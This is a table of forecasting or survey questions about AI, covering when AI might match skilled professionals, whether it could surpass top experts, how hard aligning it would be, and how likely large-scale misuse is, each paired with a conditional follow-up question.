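| Timeline | By what year is there a 50 percent chance that AI can do every task people do at a computer as well as a skilled professional? | If governments did nothing to slow AI down, what year would you give? |
| Capability ceiling | How likely is it that AI will ever outperform the best experts in every field as clearly as chess programs beat grandmasters? | If AI matched people only in 2100, how likely is it that it would reach that level within the next 50 years? |
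| Alignment difficulty | How likely is it that the first developers of human-level AI will be able to make it reliably do what they intend? | If they were all careful and had 50 years to work on the problem first, how likely would it be? |
| Ease of misuse | How likely is it that someone will use AI to kill at least 10,000 people in the next ten years? | If five people with no scientific training were determined to do this, how likely would they be to succeed without AI, and how likely with an AI that matched human experts and obeyed every instruction? |
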